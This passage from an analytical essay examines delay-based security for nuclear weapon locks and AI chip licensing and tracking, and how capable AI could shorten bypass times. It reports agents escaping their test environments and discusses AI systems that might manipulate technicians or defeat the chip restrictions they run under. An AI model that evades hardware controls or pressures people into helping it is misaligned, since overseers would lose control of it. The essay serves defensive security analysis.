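| False disablement | May leave the president without a weapon he has ordered used | Costs the price of a chip, unless many fail together |

A PAL usually has to hold only until guards arrive, but a chip's lock has to hold for most of the chip's useful life because the owner can work on it undisturbed. However, the owner has to repeat the attack on thousands of chips, and a company that buys thousands of accelerators is easier to notice than a gang with one stolen bomb.

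The response can be partly automatic, because Petrie's blocks relock when the allowance runs out. If a licence lasts *L* days and the issuer takes *d* days to learn that a chip is missing, a thief who cannot defeat the lock can use the chip for at most *d* + *L* days. With weekly licences and a month to notice the loss, that is about 37 days. Daily licences would reduce it to about 31, so faster detection would help much more than shorter licences.

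Shorter licences also make an accident more likely to stop legitimate work. Petrie suggested that licences should last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. A power cut would be harder to recover from, because every chip's allowance returns to zero when it restarts. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need new licences for all of them before it could resume work. In 1962, military commanders similarly worried that codes might not arrive in time.

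Isolated false alarms would be much easier to accept in AI chips than in a weapon. At the invented rate used earlier for nuclear weapons, one in 10,000 each year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose ten a year. At $30,000 each, that is a loss of $300,000 a year for a fleet worth $3 billion. A fault or attack that disabled the whole fleet would be much harder to accept. Petrie noted that if someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's keys, the chips that depended on them would never work again, and he recommended keeping backups in several places.

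### Chip security law and deployed features in late 2026

By early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring location checks on advanced chips by law, but not locks. The original text of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on these chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every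 year for half a century.

Companies could comply with the act in several ways, including site inspections, sworn statements and chips that report their position when they go online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review. Automatic reporting is the hardest to evade and, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the cheapest. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. None of these measures would disable a smuggled chip. In the terms used for guarded sites, the act would improve detection but add no delay, so any response would depend on investigators and prosecutors.

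In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. According to Transformer, researchers had already demonstrated timing-based location checks with H100 chips. Their demonstration supports Foster on the basic method, but it is weaker evidence than a test against an owner who is trying to cheat.

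In December 2025, Nvidia also introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor and locate their accelerators. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, reported the company's assurance that the software contained no "kill switch". It became generally available free of charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

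On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the company had not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply. The 100,000 processors are evidence that the software works for customers who install it, but these are not the customers most likely to smuggle chips.

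Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each one verify its licence before going online. The processors would then need a lock as well as a tracker. Petrie and Aarne thought that manufacturers might add simple licensing to existing accelerators through new firmware, without waiting for new chips, but they warned that firmware is not completely resistant to physical attacks.

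## Delay-based security against capable AI

The delay figures so far assume human attackers with little help from machines. But people can use capable AI to help defeat hardware they hold, such as a stolen lock or a smuggled accelerator, and an AI system may itself try to get around restrictions in the hardware it runs on. O'Gara and colleagues cited both misuse by people and loss of control over AI systems as reasons for enforcement hardware. A device that resists a thief with AI tools well may still do badly against an AI system running on it.

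AI can supply the skill that a thief with the device and tools lacks. An AI system confined to a chip may have that skill, but it cannot cut open an enclosure or probe a circuit, so it has to find a flaw in software or logic that it can reach, or get a person to help. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) thought it likely in *Provably safe systems* that advanced AI could manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. If an AI system got a technician to help, the operator would face an insider with expert advice. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and Anthropic's disclosure a few weeks earlier both describe AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that left their test environments and reached other organizations' systems.

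### Which part of the delay AI shortens

Suppose a bypass takes one expert 100 hours. He spends 80 of them on analysis, which means studying documents, code and measurements, and 20 on bench work with the device itself. If *n* copies of an AI system share the analysis and each works at *v* times human speed, the total time is

*T* = *A*/(*nv*) + *b*,

where *A* is the expert's analysis time and *b* is the bench time. With 40 copies at twice human speed, and analysis that divides perfectly, the 80 hours shrink to one and the total falls to 21. Using 1,000 copies instead would save only another 58 minutes, because physical work sets the floor.

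Real work would not divide so neatly. Each row after the second changes one assumption in this invented case.

| Assumption | Analysis (hours) | Bench work (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert without AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 40 AI copies at twice human speed | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Half the analysis cannot be divided | 20.5 | 20 | 40.5 |
| Three wrong plans each waste five hours on the bench | 1 | 35 | 36 |
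| A novice does the bench work at half the expert's speed | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Better planning halves the bench work | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Wrong plans could add far more than 15 hours if one of them ruins the only specimen. The last row shows that the floor can also drop, because good analysis may let the attacker skip some measurements. Two teams with two specimens might halve the bench time without any AI.

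The novice's row is probably the most worrying for nuclear locks. With AI help, he needs 41 hours, about twice as long as an expert with the same help, but he no longer has to find an expert. A state could already hire 40 experts and finish the analysis in two hours, so AI would save it very little time. For a small group, AI may reduce the bypass cost even more than the delay.

In the disagreement about the bombs in Turkey, Rofer considered an attacker with no special knowledge. AI that could train this attacker would bring the time needed closer to Schlosser's estimate of a few hours. But the AI could not provide a secret drawing it had never seen, and a plan based on guesses about the design would still need testing on a real weapon.

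The scoring system for smart cards gives a similar result. The hypothetical attack scored 28 points when experts in several fields spent two months discovering it and a layman carried it out. If AI let a proficient attacker discover it in under a week, the score would drop to 20 and the card's rating would fall from Moderate to Basic. The points for leaked documents, specimens and equipment would stay the same.

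An attacker who finishes the analysis before the theft, using a spare device or a leaked manual, has only the 20 hours of bench work left afterwards, and AI does not shorten that work. AI makes the biggest difference to a thief who starts from nothing. If searchers need 48 hours to find him, they would arrive 52 hours before he finished if he were an expert working unaided, but 27 hours after if he had AI help.

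AI is much less useful for guessing a random code, especially if the lock limits the number of tries. It has made some progress against encryption, however. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* described an attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES-128 cipher. The attack, found largely by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous method but still impractical, and it did not affect the full cipher.

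For an AI system attacking from inside the hardware, *b* may be zero. If the system can reach a flaw through software alone, the total can fall to the one hour of analysis. Designers of enforcement hardware therefore have good reason to ensure that any bypass requires physical work.

### Measured progress on software

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's "time horizon" is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

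In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year. With any one model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

By then AISI was running out of hard tasks. The longest took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited each one to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

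METR, a research non-profit that measures AI on software tasks, has the same difficulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, close to AISI's own figure.

A horizon measures how long a task a model can finish, not how quickly the model works. The doubling time is therefore more relevant to whether AI could do the 80 hours of analysis at all, and it is not the rate at which locks lose their delay. Neither organization can yet reliably measure performance on tasks that long, although an attacker might be able to split the work into shorter ones.

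AISI also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on an undefended small company network, which the model can access from the start. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also solved a second range, which no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts.

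AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it. The number of runs below comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

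| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These are proper delay figures, because AISI specified the attacker, its tools, its starting knowledge and the end point, which was control of the network's research section. They also show that 40 copies need not be expensive, because 40 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $6,720.

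The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was responding to alarms, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A setup error let the models start closer to the target than AISI intended, though still without login credentials. But according to Help Net Security, AISI thought larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

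According to The Standard's *AI unearths critical 'Java4Shell' flaw in hours*, the security firm Calif said in November 2026 that an OpenAI model had found a serious flaw in Java, a widely used programming language, and written a working attack in three hours for less than $200. Experts said such work used to take top specialists weeks or months. This commercial claim suggests how much AI can shorten analysis, but it is much weaker evidence than AISI's tests because nobody timed a specialist on the same flaw.

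### How far the results apply to hardware

Software is an unusually convenient target for AI. A model can copy a program, restart it after each of thousands of failed attempts, and usually see the result of each attempt within seconds. An attacker studying a physical lock may have only one, which a single mistake would ruin. Somebody also has to buy the equipment, connect it and interpret noisy measurements, and running the AI faster does not make a physical experiment finish sooner.

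But modern hardware also contains software, and its designers describe its circuits in files that AI can read. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' ability to find flaws in roots of trust, the components that check a computer's other software before it starts and sign statements about it. Enforcement hardware for AI chips would depend on similar components. Some agents looked for flaws in the code and circuit descriptions, others tried to refute those findings, and a third group tried to reproduce the remaining flaws in software tests. Across six targets, maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs.

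The agents also missed many known bugs. Of 34 that were fixed after the models' training data ended, they found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the newer Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of the 18 known bugs that other agents had spotted. Repeating the search helps, because 16 of the 25 issues found in five Flash scans appeared in only one scan. An attacker can keep searching until he finds one usable flaw, without having to find them all as a defender would like to do.

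MacDonald and colleagues worked with open designs and gave the agents a summary of each project's security goals, which an attacker facing a secret design would not have. They did not attack a physical chip, so their results are evidence about the analysis in the invented example but not about the bench work.

Repairing a flaw can take months after it is found, as happened with one in server firmware, the software that starts a computer. The flaw dated from April 2008 and had survived security audits and automated testing (Faisal, *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, 2026). Google's AI found it in May 2026, and Anthropic's found it independently in September (AIAIAI.FYI, *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw*, 2026). The EDK II project's maintainers corrected the code on 15 October. One manufacturer's repaired versions date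 from mid-November, and Anthropic expected the rest to take months. A flaw in the permanent part of a chip would be worse, because nobody can repair it after manufacture.

There is little evidence about AI in physical attacks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey published in June, claims that AI agents reduce the expertise and cost needed for side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals a device gives off while it works. Its example framework suggests that AI can help, but does not measure how much time AI saves. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), published in May, said that the use of AI in this field had not yet been systematically studied.

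Two publications from August 2026 also point to gaps in research and in the abilities of AI tools. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 papers, found that researchers had done comparatively little work on low-level analysis. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* concluded that current AI tools do not understand how several chips work together in one package, as they do in modern AI accelerators. These gaps may close, and a lack of published research does not show that a well-funded attacker has not done the work privately.

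### Proof instead of delay

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that safety against an adversary much more intelligent than people requires mathematical proof, and they did not want to rely on delay. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said the aim was to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". Their argument has four steps.

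1. However intelligent an AI system is, it cannot prove a false mathematical statement.
2. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. One existing checker has only about 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI can therefore write both a program and the proof that it is safe, and people only have to trust the checker and the specification.
3. Secure hardware can refuse to act unless a request satisfies a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro called this a "provable contract".
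4. If no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate the specification, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

They wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. A chip might run only programs that came with a valid proof, or stop when it ran out of digital tokens, much like Petrie's licensed chips.

Tegmark and Omohundro mentioned the eight-zero missile code as an example of poor security in critical systems. It also shows what a proof can miss. Engineers could have validly proved that the launch system accepted only the correct code, even though that code was eight zeros. To prevent this, the specification would have needed a rule against obvious codes.

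The fourth step is sound for a formal model with a finite number of states, but every coded lock has an input that opens it. For such a lock, engineers can prove at most that a guess is very unlikely to succeed. Digital signatures, which provable contracts would use, also depend on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be. In July, Mythos Preview also successfully attacked a small test version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack did not affect any system in use, but it shows that AI can find weaknesses in schemes that experts are still considering.

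AI has become better at writing software with proofs. In a later talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supported using AI to write verified software. But he did not think it could replace other work on AI safety, or that developers who used verified tools instead of general AI would be able to compete.

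A more basic difficulty for locks is that a proof covers a mathematical model of a device, not the physical device an attacker would have. Engineers might prove that a chip's logic never releases a key without a valid signature. The proof assumes that every part of the chip behaves as the model specifies, so a defect, a physical attack or a secret change at the factory could mean that a valid proof no longer applies to the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cited a backdoor that researchers had hidden in a tiny part of a chip.

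They acknowledged this gap and called for methods to measure how far a physical device can depart from its model. To counter tampering, they proposed surrounding the device with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, acceleration and pressure, and they wanted proof that these would detect every physically possible attack. A formal rule would determine when the device warned others of an attack and when it erased its keys. An attacker could still destroy the device but could not take control of it.

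That proof would need its own model of the sensors, the device and everything an attacker could do to them. Tegmark and Omohundro recognized that someone might fool a sensor, so they suggested comparing several. This makes deception harder, but engineers would still have to estimate how much harder. Like a nuclear weapon's disabling system, key erasure then depends on the chance that the mechanism acts in time. Tegmark and Omohundro also accepted that an attacker might trigger the erasure to put the device out of use.

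They cited Intel's Software Guard Extensions, a form of trusted execution, as one example of existing secure hardware. They had not claimed that Intel's product was provably safe, so the $50 attack on its protections two years later does not refute their argument.

The proposal for verified software still seems valuable against the part of an attack that AI speeds up most. The 40 AI copies would have fewer flaws to find, which might force the attacker to return to physical work on the device. Verified software would help even more against an AI system confined to a chip, because that system can't do physical work.

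### Keeping delay useful

Delay can still protect a device if somebody detects the attack, responders are fast enough, and engineers update its delay rating as AI improves. Detection gets harder because much of the attack can now take place on rented computers far from the device. Guards can notice only the work done on the device itself, and not even that if the owner is the attacker. An AI system confined to a chip is easier to watch because its operators can log what it does, but somebody has to read the logs before the AI succeeds.

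The Zero Energy results suggest how fast the response must be. If defenders noticed an attack after two hours and needed another six to shut it down, they would have stopped a median run of GPT-6 Astra with almost 35 hours to spare, and a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra with about seven. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have finished more than two and a half hours before they could stop it.

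Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The range had no such team, so the test also gave no evidence that a model could not. Haigh advised organizations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days and to be ready to isolate compromised systems. Automatic responses such as key erasure or an expiring licence can be even faster, but they cause more false alarms.

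Ratings also need an expiry date. Suppose that AI halves the time needed for analysis every *h* months while bench work stays the same. After *m* months, the delay is

*D*(*m*) = *b* + *A* × 2<sup>−*m*/*h*</sup>.

If the 80 hours of analysis in the earlier example halve every six months (an invented rate) and the 20 hours of bench work stay constant, the total delay falls from 100 hours to 40 after one year and 25 after two. If responders need 30 hours, the lock stops giving them enough time after 18 months. If they need only 15, the lock gives them enough time however fast the analysis becomes, because the bench work alone takes 20. Designers can therefore rely less on forecasts of AI progress by making the physical work last longer than the response, although better tools or robots could eventually shorten that work too.

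Such forecasts are unreliable even over short periods. AISI's experts designed Zero Energy themselves and still overestimated how long it would last. Engadget reported that the NCSC now advises organizations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Owners of smart cards and government cabinets, however, work on schedules of years or decades.

A laboratory could at least let its testers use the best AI available and record the model and date with the result, as it already records their tools. The owner of a device in service can learn from retesting when the guards' response has become too slow, although retesting will not strengthen the device. If a lock's tested delay falls from 40 hours to 25 and nobody can replace the lock for five years, the owner can still move the guards closer or take the device somewhere safer.
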